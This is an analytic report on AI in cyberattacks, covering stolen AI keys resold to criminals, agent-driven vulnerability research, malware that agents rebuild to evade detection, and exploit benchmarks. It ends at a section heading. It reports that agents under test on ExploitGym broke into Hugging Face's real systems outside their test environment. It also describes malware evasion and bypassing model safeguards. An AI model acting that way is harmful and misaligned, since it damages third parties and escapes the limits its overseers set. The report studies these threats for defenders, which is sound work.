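An AI key lets a program use a company's model and charges the cost to the key's owner. Anthropic explains that a thief gains something to sell, computing power that somebody else pays for, and cover, because the activity appears under the owner's name. In three cases, attackers used victims' keys to attack others at the victims' expense. Suspected ShinyHunters affiliates used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain, which they broke into. GTG-50020 switched to its victim's keys automatically. A lone activist ran a month-long hacking campaign entirely on stolen keys.

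Security specialists call this kind of theft "LLMjacking". Sysdig dates the first documented attacks to mid-2024, so the trade began before attackers were known to run whole intrusions with agents. It had become more organised by the winter of 2025–26, when Pillar Security uncovered a campaign by three linked actors. Techzine's *First large scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* reports that the actors found exposed AI systems, checked that the systems worked and sold access to them. Decoy systems recorded 35,000 attack sessions, but this figure does not show how many real companies lost anything.

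Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) reports that Google's Mandiant responded to several such incidents in 2026, some of which cost the victim more than $100,000 in a day. In several of them, the intruders turned on AI services that were switched off, so even a company that doesn't use AI can receive a large bill for it.

Google also found that some groups break in and steal access, while others pool it and sell subscriptions to criminals. One such service charges about $60 a month for unlimited use of what it claims are the most advanced models. A thief who supplied it with stolen keys made more than 500,000 requests in under eight hours, which cost the victim nearly $1 million, or about $2 per request. The service would need a month's fees from over 16,000 subscribers to cover such a bill itself.

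Google infers from the low price that the service can make a profit only with stolen keys. The price alone does not prove this, because a reseller can also profit at a low price by cheating its customers. Anthropic found one group that advertised cheap access to Claude but secretly sent customers' requests to a different model. The group also stole customers' Claude credentials and sold them to other resellers. The fact that a thief was supplying the $60 service is better evidence that it depends on theft.

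Criminals have started to sell attack software designed for stolen AI API keys. The security company Bitsight studied thousands of posts on 16 criminal forums between February and August 2026 and found a seller offering an AI agent that attacks a list of targets at the key owner's expense. According to Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (2026), the seller claimed 1,072 findings on 199 machines, which Bitsight could not verify, and a "finding" may be a minor weakness that gives no access. AI-related discussion on the forums grew by 45 percent over the period, but this measures criminals' interest rather than their attacks.

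Heelan predicted that attackers would be limited by how much model use they could afford, and stolen keys loosen that limit. An attacker can spend someone else's money on searching for vulnerabilities as easily as on examining hundreds of networks, so the keys help with both kinds of AI use. But the supply is unreliable. The $60 service has announced several outages, probably because victims discovered the thefts and cancelled their keys. Criminals can also avoid needing keys by running open models on rented servers, and Bitsight saw mentions of such models rise sharply.

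The trade also makes attackers harder to count. When an AI company traces an attack to a stolen key, it finds the customer whose key was stolen. A reseller may send many criminals' requests through one key, while a single criminal who keeps changing keys may look like several users. Studies that treat each account as one attacker, such as the one by Guru and colleagues, will become less accurate as more attackers use stolen access.

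### Autonomy and severity

Anthropic attaches two caveats to its cases. The first is that humans remained heavily involved in the decisions that mattered most to them, namely choosing targets, turning stolen material into money and reviewing the results. These decisions take little time compared with the intrusion itself, and a bad one can lose the attacker the whole payment, so attackers have less reason to leave them to an agent.

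The decisions people still make can limit the number of victims. If each extortion takes one person two working days, five people can handle about 50 victims a month, however many networks their agents enter. FortiBleed's operators seem to have reached such a limit, since they exploited only a small part of the access they had. Selling access in bulk takes less work per victim, so agents may increase resale more than extortion.

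Anthropic's second caveat is that an attack's autonomy (how much of it proceeds without a person) is separate from its severity (how much harm it does). In several of the most serious compromises that Anthropic found, a human directed every step of the operation.

GTG-50014 is a partial example. The affiliate whose agents did nearly all the work took data from about 200 customers of one supplier. In a different breach, an attacker used Claude to understand a supplier's systems and build tools for copying data in bulk, and took data from thousands of the supplier's customers. Anthropic describes Claude's role in that breach more as assistance, but does not say how closely the attacker directed each step. That breach also began with a familiar type of vulnerability in the supplier's software rather than a stolen password.

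The harm depended heavily on what the victims held. At one technology provider, the affiliates stole more than a terabyte of data, including millions of payment card records and hundreds of thousands of national identity numbers. At an airline, they reached systems with tens of millions of passenger records. They also made the unverified claim that they could control the charging of electric cars at the homes of an energy company's customers, which would be a different kind of danger.

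Autonomy mainly changes which victims are worth attacking. Suppose an intrusion costs $5,000 in skilled labour and one attempt in ten succeeds. The attacker then needs more than $50,000 per success to make a profit. If agents reduce the cost to $500, victims who can pay just over $5,000 become worth attacking. These additional victims would be smaller, so the average harm per victim could fall while total harm rises.

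Anthropic chose its cases for being notable, so they cannot show how closely autonomy and severity are related in attacks generally. An attack that people direct by hand would probably need to do serious harm to be included, whereas a highly autonomous one might be included for its autonomy alone. This selection can make autonomy and severity look unrelated even if autonomous attacks do more harm on average.

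Measuring them separately is still useful. The risk score in Anthropic's study of banned accounts combined them, so a burst of failed automated attacks could rank close to a single human-directed theft that exposed millions of people.

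## Attackers who used AI to write exploits and malware

Criminals who steal and resell access rely mostly on credentials, but some attackers have used AI to develop new ways to break in. In May 2026, Google reported the first zero-day exploit that it believes attackers developed with AI. Four months later, Anthropic described a group whose agents searched continuously for vulnerabilities, a lone activist who broke into websites through an undocumented flaw, and Russian spies whose agents rebuilt malware whenever security software detected it.

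### The zero-day that Google attributes to AI

According to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), several prominent criminals were planning to attack many organisations at once. Their exploit targeted a popular open-source tool for administering computer systems through a web browser. It bypassed two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity after the password. Google alerted the tool's developers, who have since released a fix.

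It is unclear whether the exploit ever worked on a victim. Google writes only that its discovery "may have prevented" the attack. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) adds that the criminals' mistakes in implementing the exploit probably hindered them, so the plan might have failed even if Google hadn't found it. The Next Web's *Google found the first AI-generated zero-day exploit* credits Google's bug-hunting agent, Big Sleep, with finding the flaw in time, but Google's account doesn't connect Big Sleep with this case.

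Google does not believe the criminals used its own model, Gemini, so it probably has no record of their requests. It infers AI's role from the exploit script, which was full of explanatory notes like those in teaching material. The script also had a detailed help menu and textbook formatting, and it included a severity score for the flaw that Google considers hallucinated.

The score is the strongest sign. Official scores normally appear once a vulnerability is public, and a criminal has little reason to make one up for a private tool. A model trained on thousands of vulnerability write-ups might add a score because they usually include one. The notes and formatting are weaker signs, since careful programmers also write this way. Together, these signs make it likely that a model wrote at least part of the script.

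Google has "high confidence" that AI also helped to discover the flaw. The script's style cannot show this, because a person could have found the flaw and then asked a model to write the code. The type of flaw is better evidence. The developers had built an exception into the login process that contradicted its own security rule. Conventional bug-finding tools tend to miss such contradictions because they mostly look for crashes and mishandled input, whereas a language model can compare what code is meant to do with what it does. An experienced human reader can also do this, so the evidence that AI found the flaw is weaker than the evidence that it wrote the script.

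How much the criminals gained from using AI is also uncertain. The Next Web quotes Google as saying the group has "a strong record of high-profile incidents and mass exploitation", so it might have found or bought a similar exploit without AI. Many programmers now use models to write scripts they could write themselves. This is the first such case that Google has recognised, but an AI-written exploit without the odd score and the notes could easily have passed for human work.

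The exploit worked only if the attacker already had a valid password. Suppose a criminal has working passwords for 1,000 accounts on the tool, and 700 of those accounts require a second proof of identity. The criminal can enter 300 accounts without the exploit and all 1,000 with it. The exploit would have been most valuable to someone who was already good at collecting credentials, so even this case depends partly on the trade in stolen access.

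### A group that searched for flaws around the clock

The group that Anthropic calls GTG-10007 devoted much more effort to finding vulnerabilities. Its members spoke Chinese and probably lived in Changsha, and Anthropic considers their work espionage. Anthropic says that two of the operators were undergraduates, which implies a larger group, although CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* attributes the exploit research to two undergraduates. One of the undergraduates had interned at a Chinese security company and was applying for an offensive role at another, so the case is weak evidence of what complete beginners can do.

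The group's agents examined network appliances, such as the devices that connect an organisation to the internet, and a major security product designed to detect intruders. They suggested possible flaws, wrote exploits for them, tested the exploits on copies of the products in the group's laboratory and revised them until they worked. The agents could keep doing this while the operators were away.

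Anthropic's account covers several kinds of result, which are easy to run together:

| Kind of result | What Anthropic reports |
|---|---|
| Possible zero-day findings | More than a dozen in one month, from one workflow that examined network appliances |
| Unknown vulnerabilities validated in the group's laboratory | "Multiple", in the security product |
| Working exploits | For several families of network and security appliances |
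| Attempts on real organisations | Attacks on the same appliances at multiple government organisations |
| Break-ins attributed to a newly found vulnerability | None |

The dozen findings and the validated vulnerabilities concern different products, so they can't be combined into a success rate. A possible finding may be a misreading of the code, a flaw that no attacker can reach, or one that the maker already knows about. Even if only a quarter of the dozen were real, the group would have found three zero-days in a month. By Google's count, attackers of all kinds exploited an average of 11 zero-days a month in 2026. That count leaves out flaws that attackers have found but not yet used, so the comparison gives only a sense of scale.

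The laboratory results are more trustworthy because a test can expose a false finding before anyone relies on it. They are good evidence that attackers can use agents to find unknown vulnerabilities in serious products, and that they could do so with models less capable than Claude Mythos Preview.

There is much less evidence that these discoveries harmed anyone. GTG-10007 targeted about fifty organisations. It stole student data from an education company, entered a retailer's live systems and obtained citizens' records from a government agency in Southeast Asia. Anthropic does not say that any of these intrusions used a vulnerability from the research programme. The operators worked hands-on only against victims in China, and they gained some of that access through weak or stolen passwords and exposed management pages.

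The link may be missing because Anthropic sees only part of what attackers do. Once an exploit works, the attacker can use it without Claude or give it to someone else. Spies also have a reason to save a zero-day for an important target, since every use gives defenders a chance to discover it. The exploits may therefore have had victims Anthropic doesn't know about, or they may have had none.

Anthropic believes Claude meaningfully accelerated the research, but doesn't say how much the same people found before they used AI.

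The group's method also makes it harder to separate better exploits from better coordination. In its reconnaissance and intrusions, a lead agent divided the work among many others, and saved records let the group resume a campaign where it had stopped. The group organised its search for flaws in a similar way, with agents examining different components in parallel. Agents that are cheap to run and well organised can search code for new vulnerabilities as well as attack more organisations, so better coordination can itself increase the supply of exploits.

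### A lone activist with an undocumented flaw

The clearest example of an AI-assisted exploit that demonstrably worked on real victims comes from a much smaller operation, GTG-50029. This was one French-speaking activist who used stolen AI keys to attack European political parties, media, think tanks and their software suppliers in spring 2026. Anthropic reports that Claude helped the activist develop and debug an exploit for a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, a popular program for running websites. The exploit gave the activist an administrator account without a valid password on at least four sites.

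Anthropic does not say whether Claude or the activist first noticed the flaw. But a single person successfully exploited a vulnerability that was not publicly known, which is roughly what we would expect if the exploit claim is true.

The exploit was only part of the campaign. The activist got inside at least 14 of 42 targets, so most of the known break-ins probably happened in other ways. At a provider of political campaign software, an exposed search function was enough to extract about 140,000 records, some including people's political opinions.

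Much of the potential harm came from a search engine the activist built, which played no part in the break-in. It combined the stolen files with tens of millions of entries from earlier breaches, including health identifiers. It then appeared on the dark web, where visitors could search by name for people affiliated with a political movement. AI made this attacker more dangerous by making stolen data easier to use, an effect that neither the exploit claim nor the coordination claim describes well. In SaferAI's model, this effect would count as more damage per successful attack.

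### Malware that agents rebuilt after each detection

GTG-20006 is harder to classify as a case of either better exploit code or faster coordination. Anthropic considers it a Russian espionage operation and says this is consistent with public reporting that links the group to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian hacking group. It targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and was particularly interested in military drones.

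The group's agents checked whether security products detected its malware. When one did, the agents changed and rebuilt the malware until the products no longer detected it, then prepared the new version for use. A human operator intervened mainly to refine the workflows.

Each new version was better code in the narrow sense that current security software did not recognise it. That advantage would last only until the new version was detected, so its value depended on how quickly the group had a replacement ready. Suppose security software starts detecting each version after ten days. If programmers need another ten days to rebuild it, the group has undetected malware half the time. If agents can rebuild it in one day, the group has undetected malware for ten days out of every eleven, or 91 percent of the time, even if the agents' code is no better than the programmers'.

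Anthropic argues that this shifts the burden back to defenders, who used to force attackers into expensive redevelopment whenever they published a way to recognise a tool. It adds the qualifier "at least in theory" and does not report how long the rebuilding took or how often it happened. The argument also applies mainly to software that looks for known malicious files. Defenders who watch for suspicious behaviour, such as an account suddenly exporting a whole mailbox, can still catch an intruder whose malware is new.

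Much of the group's success did not depend on malware. It read email at at least eight organisations after tricking people into approving access through a legitimate login process. It also used stolen credentials at a government technology authority in North Africa and took more than 300,000 national identity records. The group had an exploit chain for iPhones, but Anthropic doesn't say AI wrote it.

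Anthropic notes that Microsoft had already described one of the group's methods, which was to infect hotel guests' devices through the companies that run hotel Wi-Fi. Microsoft's description supports the claim that the attacks took place, but not Anthropic's account of what the agents did.

### Exploits for vulnerabilities that already have a fix

Attackers can benefit from AI that writes exploits without discovering new vulnerabilities. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) found measurable changes in how fast people discover and exploit vulnerabilities. TechRadar's *It is possible that threat actors are finding it more accessible* (2026) reports that exploited vulnerabilities rose from an average of 10.5 a month in 2025 to 18 in 2026. If those totals include zero-days, which rose from 8 to 11, exploited N-days rose from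 about 2.5 to 7 a month and account for most of the increase.

These numbers fit Google's view that N-days suit language models better than zero-days do. But attackers also had more vulnerabilities to choose from, because monthly disclosures of new ones doubled between January and August. Defenders who use AI to find vulnerabilities may be adding to those disclosures. TechRadar describes a vulnerability in BeyondTrust's software that a research company's AI agent found and attackers began exploiting within days of its disclosure.

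AI may have helped with several steps of an attack on PaperCut, a program for managing printers. OKDIARIO's *La era de los ataques autónomos con IA ha llegado* reports that researchers had working, AI-made exploits for two PaperCut vulnerabilities within a day. Four days after the disclosure, an attacker who had probably also used AI struck hundreds of organisations. According to Mynavi News' *Google、AIが人の手を借りずにサイバー攻撃を実行する事例を初確認* (2026), AI is thought to have helped that attacker develop and test the exploit and select targets. Four days is not unusually fast, but the PaperCut attacker seems to have built the exploit, while Medusa's quicker attacks use exploits made by others.

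Google's other example, the scaffold that turned security updates into attacks without human help, is better evidence of automation than of harm. NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* reports that the server also held stolen data, but Google did not establish that the scaffold's exploits had obtained it. Password-guessing scripts on the same server could also have been used to obtain the data. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) reports that a comment in the settings described the system as a "pilot", so it may still have been undergoing testing.

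### New vulnerabilities and familiar techniques

Anthropic concludes that none of the operations in its September document depended on an entirely new technique. This is consistent with the document's account of unknown vulnerabilities in a security product and an undocumented flaw in WordPress because, as in Verizon's comparison, a familiar technique can exploit a new vulnerability. The activist, for example, used an undocumented flaw to break in through a public website, which is an old technique.

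The distinction matters to defenders because knowing a technique mostly helps them notice an intrusion. Someone who watches for unexpected administrator accounts may catch the activist regardless of the flaw used to create the account. Knowing the technique helps much less with keeping the intruder out, because there is no fix for the flaw to install.

Anthropic's conclusion only weakly supports the coordination claim, because it would still be true if every intrusion in the document had begun with a zero-day that AI had found.

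A vulnerability can also sound more important than it is because it is new. A company's website may contain flaws that nobody has recorded because nobody else uses the same code. An agent that finds one of these flaws has found a new vulnerability, but can use it only against that company's site.

How the attackers got in better supports the coordination claim. The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates mostly used credentials, GTG-20006 mainly tricked people into granting access, and only the activist's campaign has confirmed victims of an AI-assisted exploit for an undocumented flaw. The known harm in Anthropic's cases up to August 2026 therefore came mostly from familiar weaknesses. This record probably understates the role of new exploits, because they are harder for victims to trace than stolen passwords.

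## Claude Mythos Preview and tests of exploit writing

Investigators have confirmed few victims of AI-written exploits, so the best evidence for the claim that AI agents write better exploit code comes from tests. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) describes the best-known ones. Anthropic published it on 7 April 2026, the day it announced the model. In about a month, Mythos Preview found thousands of apparent vulnerabilities in widely used software and wrote working exploits for some of them.

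### How Anthropic searched for vulnerabilities

The researchers gave the model a program and its source code on an isolated computer and asked it to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, identified possible mistakes and ran the program to check them. Many copies worked in parallel on different files, starting with those the model had rated most likely to contain serious mistakes. A final copy discarded reports of trivial problems. In almost every case, nobody intervened after the initial request. Anthropic had used the same simple scaffold with earlier models, so the improvement over them probably came from the model itself.

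The oldest vulnerability, in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash machines remotely. The model also found a 17-year-old vulnerability in the operating system FreeBSD and wrote an exploit that gives an outsider full control of some file servers. In FFmpeg, a heavily tested video program, it found a 16-year-old mistake that the researchers think would be hard to exploit.

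People had checked only a small share of the findings. Professional reviewers hired by Anthropic examined 198 reports. Their severity ratings matched the model's in 89 percent of cases and were within one level in 98 percent. The researchers project from this that the remaining reports include over a thousand critical vulnerabilities and thousands of high-severity ones. The 198 may not be typical, because Anthropic sends the most serious-looking reports to reviewers first. The model's rating may also have influenced any reviewers who saw it before choosing their own.

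Most of the reported vulnerabilities involve mishandled memory. False alarms are a minor problem for these bugs because a standard testing tool detects the error when it occurs. The earlier model Opus 4.6 found 112 such bugs in Firefox, all of them real. No equivalent tool exists for mistakes in a program's logic, like the one behind the zero-day that Google attributed to AI, so reports of these mistakes need more human checking.

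Anthropic withheld most of the details because the software had no fixes yet. It published digital fingerprints of some of its reports and promised to release each report within 135 days of notifying the software's maker. A fingerprint lets outsiders confirm later that nobody has altered the report, but it does not show that the report is correct.

### From vulnerability to working exploit

The clearest comparison with an earlier model uses vulnerabilities that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox. Opus 4.6 turned them into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times. That number counts successful attempts, so many of them may have used the same vulnerability. The test also left out Firefox's sandbox, which stops malicious code on a web page from reaching the rest of the computer. An attacker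 would have needed another exploit to get past it.

A second test covered about a thousand open-source projects, with one attempt at each of roughly 7,000 places where an attacker could feed in data. The researchers graded the results on five levels of severity. Opus 4.6 reached the third level once and never went higher. Mythos Preview reached the fifth level, full control of what the program does next, on ten fully updated targets. Because agents can make thousands of attempts without tiring, ten successes in 7,000 is a more useful rate for them than it would be for a human expert.

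The researchers also gave the model a list of 100 Linux vulnerabilities that already had fixes. It chose 40 that looked exploitable and wrote working exploits for more than half of them. These exploits give an ordinary user full control of a machine, so an attacker needs some access to it first. The model also found Linux vulnerabilities that an attacker could trigger from another computer, but it could not write a working exploit for any of them.

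The computing costs were low. A thousand searches of OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen findings, at perhaps $500 each. The search that found the 27-year-old vulnerability cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which search would succeed. One of the more complicated Linux exploits took less than a day and cost under $2,000. One thief charged nearly $1 million of model use to a victim's account in eight hours, which would pay for about 500 such exploits. These costs exclude the wages of the people who check the results, although a criminal can skip much of the checking and try the exploit.

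Some Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Claude Mythos Preview one evening for an exploit that would let them run code on a machine remotely, and had a working one by morning. We would expect results like this if AI agents help attackers by writing better exploit code. But this is an anecdote, and the researchers do not report how often such requests failed.

### How exploit benchmarks work

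A benchmark gives different models the same tasks so that outsiders can compare them. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark built from 898 real vulnerabilities that already have fixes. They come from ordinary programs, the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system) and V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. Academics designed the benchmark with feedback from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

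For each task, the agent receives the program, its source code, a description of the vulnerability and an input that triggers it. The agent has two hours to turn that input into an exploit. The test environment contains a freshly generated secret that the agent can read only by running code it has no permission to run, so submitting the secret shows that the agent has broken in. A separate judging agent then checks whether the exploit used the intended vulnerability. In a sample of 58 successful break-ins, one of the two judging agents agreed with human experts every time and the other agreed 56 times.

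*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) uses fewer and harder targets, 41 vulnerabilities in V8. Google pays $10,000 to the first researcher who submits a working exploit for any of them. The benchmark divides exploitation into 16 steps, from reaching the faulty code to running code of the attacker's choice, so it also shows how far a failed attempt got. Software checks every step with random values that change each time, so an agent cannot pass by guessing or by claiming success. The agent receives the fix for the vulnerability, much as an attacker would after a security update. It has 300 turns, each consisting of some reasoning and one action.

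Scores depend on the budget, since a two-hour limit penalises slow models and a limit on turns penalises models that take many small steps. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute, found that success rates rise when agents can process more text. When Wang and colleagues gave Mythos Preview six hours per task, it was still solving new tasks late in that period, whereas Opus 4.6 stopped improving after half an hour. A well-funded attacker could therefore do better than a benchmark score suggests.

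### Scores up to September 2026

In ExploitGym's first results, from May 2026, Mythos Preview solved 157 of the 898 tasks, or 17 percent. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 120, Opus 4.6 solved 15 and the open model GLM-5.1 solved 4. GPT-5.5 cost about $35 per task, or about $260 per successful exploit when failures are included. On ExploitBench, Mythos Preview exploited 18 of the 41 vulnerabilities to run code of its choice. The best public model, GPT-5.5, did so with one, and only when it used OpenAI's own scaffold.

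OpenAI published newer results in September, when it started to release GPT-6 Astra. The table shows the scores in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

| Model | ExploitGym | ExploitBench | OpenAI's newer version of ExploitBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.4% | 100% | 39.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 30.4% | Not given | Not given |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 30.3% | 78.5% | 5.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 28.4% | Not given | Not given |
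| Claude Opus 5 | 22.0% | 70% | Not given |

The Fable scores come from Mythos, which OpenAI describes as the same model with fewer safeguards. OpenAI also tested its own two models without production safeguards, so the scores measure what the models can do rather than what ordinary customers can get from them.

Comparing the May and September scores on ExploitGym would exaggerate the progress between them. TestingCatalog's *OpenAI launches new security tools and updates GPT-5.5-Cyber* gives GPT-5.5 a score of 26 percent in June, about twice what Wang and colleagues measured. Different test conditions probably explain much of that gap. TestingCatalog also reports 39.5 percent for GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version restricted to verified defenders, so Astra's 42.4 percent was only a small advance on a specialised model from three months earlier.

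Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench is also hard to interpret. The 41 vulnerabilities are public, and the model may have learned about some of them in training. OpenAI therefore built the newer version from 20 V8 vulnerabilities that became public between June and August 2026, on which Astra scored 39 percent. Familiarity may have inflated the first score, or the new tasks may be harder. Some of the vulnerabilities may be impossible to exploit fully.

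GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5 percent on the same test, partly because of the turn limit, and 11.5 percent when the limits interfered less. Astra's score was about seven times the first figure and a little over three times the second, although Astra ran under the standard limits in both comparisons. During this test, Astra also found and used two zero-days, which it cannot have memorised.

### The rise during 2025

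Irregular, a company that tests models for AI developers, recorded an earlier jump. Its *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reports that leading models solved almost none of the company's hardest tasks until mid-2025 and about 60 percent of them by late autumn. These tasks require expert skills, such as combining several vulnerabilities into one exploit or working out an undocumented system. Irregular keeps the tasks private, so models are unlikely to have seen the answers in training.

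The figures are averages for the best models available at each time, and the scaffolds also changed. Irregular attributes the increase to better reasoning, training data and scaffolds. The trend therefore shows what the best available systems could do, but not how much of the improvement came from the models alone.

Anthropic found that Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026, had a success rate near zero at writing exploits without human help. Irregular's 60 percent is probably higher because its tasks are self-contained puzzles with a clear goal, whereas Anthropic's tests used large real programs that developers had spent years fixing. Models succeeded at expert-level puzzles at least several months before they had comparable success on real software.

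*Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (Adkins, Evron and Schneier, October 2025) claimed that AI agents rivalled and sometimes surpassed elite human hackers in sophistication. This was premature for exploits against well-defended software, since Opus 4.6, released later, solved only 15 of the ExploitGym tasks. The paper also argued that an agent needs to excel in only one of speed, scale, scope or sophistication to be useful, and this argument does not depend on exploit writing.

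### What an attacker needs beyond a benchmark exploit

Benchmarks often switch off defences that real computers have. ExploitGym's main results come from programs without defences such as random placement of data in memory, which makes it hard for an exploit to find what it needs. When Wang and colleagues switched these defences on and repeated the tasks that models had solved, Mythos Preview's 157 successes fell to 45 and GPT-5.5's 120 fell to 21. Lee and Brumley argue that a test without such defences measures a different ability. ExploitBench keeps V8's defences on, but a successful exploit controls roughly one browser tab, and an attacker still has to escape the tab to reach the rest of the computer.

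These tests also give the agent the location of the vulnerability. This is realistic for N-days but not for zero-days, which attackers have to find first. In ExploitGym, Mythos Preview broke in another 69 times, and GPT-5.5 another 90 times, through vulnerabilities they found themselves instead of the ones they had been given. These were usually easier vulnerabilities nearby. The official scores exclude these break-ins, so they understate how often the agents got in.

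Reliability matters more in an attack than in a test. An ExploitGym agent can restart the target after a crash and try again, and one success is enough. An exploit that works once in five attempts and crashes the target the other four times would probably pass the test, but a real victim might notice the crashes and investigate. Models can sometimes make exploits more reliable. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview wrote an almost perfectly reliable exploit for a V8 vulnerability whose public exploits worked only some of the time. One of ExploitBench's creators had earlier discussed the same approach with another expert and dismissed it as too complex.

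An exploit may also fail on a slightly different version of the program. Carlini and colleagues note that their Linux exploits would probably stop working if someone rebuilt the system with other settings. Attackers often do not know the victim's exact version, and the FortiGate attackers recorded such failures. A model that can write an exploit in hours could adapt it for each victim, but it would need accurate reconnaissance and ideally a copy of the victim's system to test on.

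These obstacles are smaller for smart contracts, programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency, because their code is usually public and an attacker can test an exploit on an exact copy. Cheng and colleagues ran a simulation with 12 contracts that real attackers had exploited in 2026, allowing each model eight attempts per contract. Mythos Preview exploited all 12 and took assets worth $35 million, about 75 percent more than the next-best model. The sample is small, and the total depends heavily on how much money a few of the contracts held.

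Attackers also need a model that won't refuse their requests. With OpenAI's normal safeguards on, GPT-5.5 made no progress towards an exploit on any ExploitGym task. But Wang and colleagues used ordinary requests and did not test whether a determined attacker could get around the safeguards. GLM-5.1's 4 successes roughly indicate what an attacker could do with an open model in May 2026.

Agents can sometimes do harm outside their test environment. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) acknowledges that agents being tested on ExploitGym compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. These agents could evidently break into a real organisation, but we cannot infer from this incident how often an exploit written for a benchmark would work elsewhere.

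### Outside checks and sceptics

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* calls the model "a step up over previous frontier models" in a field that was already improving rapidly. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits* reports that AISI also found the model could not reliably attack hardened networks on its own.

The academic benchmarks are only a partial check on Anthropic's claims. The company ran Mythos Preview on both itself. It gave the ExploitBench researchers complete records of the attempts, and they verified the results. For ExploitGym, only a Claude agent judged whether Mythos Preview had used the intended vulnerability, while two agents from different companies judged this for most other models. Relying on a single judge could have affected the count of 157, but not the 226 times the model submitted the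 correct secret.

*The AI Security Landscape*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, argues that Mythos Preview was barely ahead of the existing trend. On one benchmark, Mythos Preview scored 93 percent, while the best models at the start of 2026 had scored about 80. But a benchmark that older models nearly solve leaves little room for a higher score. The failure rate fell by about two-thirds, from about 20 percent to 7, and ExploitGym and ExploitBench show a much larger gap between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6. The Forum's stronger evidence is that researchers at Berkeley found 15 zero-days in open-source software with the models of spring 2025, so AI was already discovering new vulnerabilities a year before Anthropic's announcement. The bigger change in 2026 was in AI's ability to turn vulnerabilities into exploits.

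Mohammad Ahmad is sceptical in West Virginia University's *Mythos AI is a cybersecurity threat, but it doesn't rewrite the rules* (2026). Carlini and colleagues partly agree, since the model mostly combined well-understood techniques. They reply that human experts seldom invent techniques either, so an attacker can do a great deal of damage without a new one. That is a good answer to anyone who measures danger by novelty, but it doesn't address the objection that most victims have weaknesses attackers can use without a new exploit.

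Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) reports that several companies have built harder tests because models were mastering the old ones within months. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* describes a test that uses current software and devices with no planted vulnerabilities and no hints about where to look, which removes some of the help available in ExploitGym. Irregular has also tested Astra in collaboration with OpenAI. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, but neither solved any in the hardest category. Astra found zero-days in a widely used database and in a browser's JavaScript engine, although Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox.

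Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, but OpenAI says that in expert-led assessments Astra escaped a hardened browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer. These results can both be true, because the experts may have chosen more promising targets or spent longer on them. OpenAI's post doesn't state how many attempts were made or how much guidance Astra received. The results suggest that Astra can sometimes defeat strong defences, but they don't show that it does so reliably.

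### Project Glasswing and the pace of fixing

Anthropic did not release Mythos Preview to the public. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected companies and open-source developers so that they could secure important software before attackers had anything similar. By the announcement in April, software makers had fully fixed less than 1 percent of the potential vulnerabilities the model had found.

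The 1 percent figure is less alarming than it looks because it shows how far fixing had fallen behind after a few weeks, not how many vulnerabilities will remain in the end. Anthropic had been testing the model for only about a month, and software makers commonly get 90 days to prepare a fix. Anthropic had also not yet reported many of the findings, because people first had to check them.

The shortage of people is likely to last longer. Reviewers had examined 198 reports out of thousands. If 3,000 reports were waiting and reviewers could handle 200 a month, they would need 15 months, even if the model found nothing more. Anthropic says it may eventually have to relax its reviews, which would pass more of the work to software maintainers, many of whom are already short of time. According to Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations*, the open-source project cURL stopped paying rewards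 for reported vulnerabilities after a flood of poor AI-generated reports.

Models can also help fix vulnerabilities by removing duplicate reports and drafting repairs. Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to benefit most in the long run, as they did from earlier tools that find bugs automatically, but warn of a difficult transition. Defenders have the advantage that a software maker can repair a vulnerability once for all its users, though someone still has to check that the repair doesn't break anything, and every user has to install it.

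In May, Cheng and colleagues expected models as capable as Mythos Preview to be widely available within 6 to 12 months. Astra, which scores higher on the benchmarks, began its public release in September, sooner than they expected, but the public version refuses to write exploits.

A faster supply of fixes can also expose organisations that are slow to install them. Suppose a software maker fixes 10 serious vulnerabilities a month, and AI helps it fix 50. Customers whose computers update automatically are safer, but a customer who takes a month to install updates now has about 50 publicly known vulnerabilities at a time instead of 10. Attackers with capable models may need only hours to write an exploit for one of them.

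## Tests in which AI agents attack whole networks

A working exploit usually gives an attacker control of one program or one machine. To reach a company's customer database, the attacker may have to find and enter several more machines. Exploit benchmarks don't show whether an agent can do this, so researchers put agents into whole networks, most of them simulated, and record how far they get. In 2025 most agents failed early. By April 2026 the best could sometimes finish an attack that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates would take a human expert 20 hours.

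### How "The Last Ones" works

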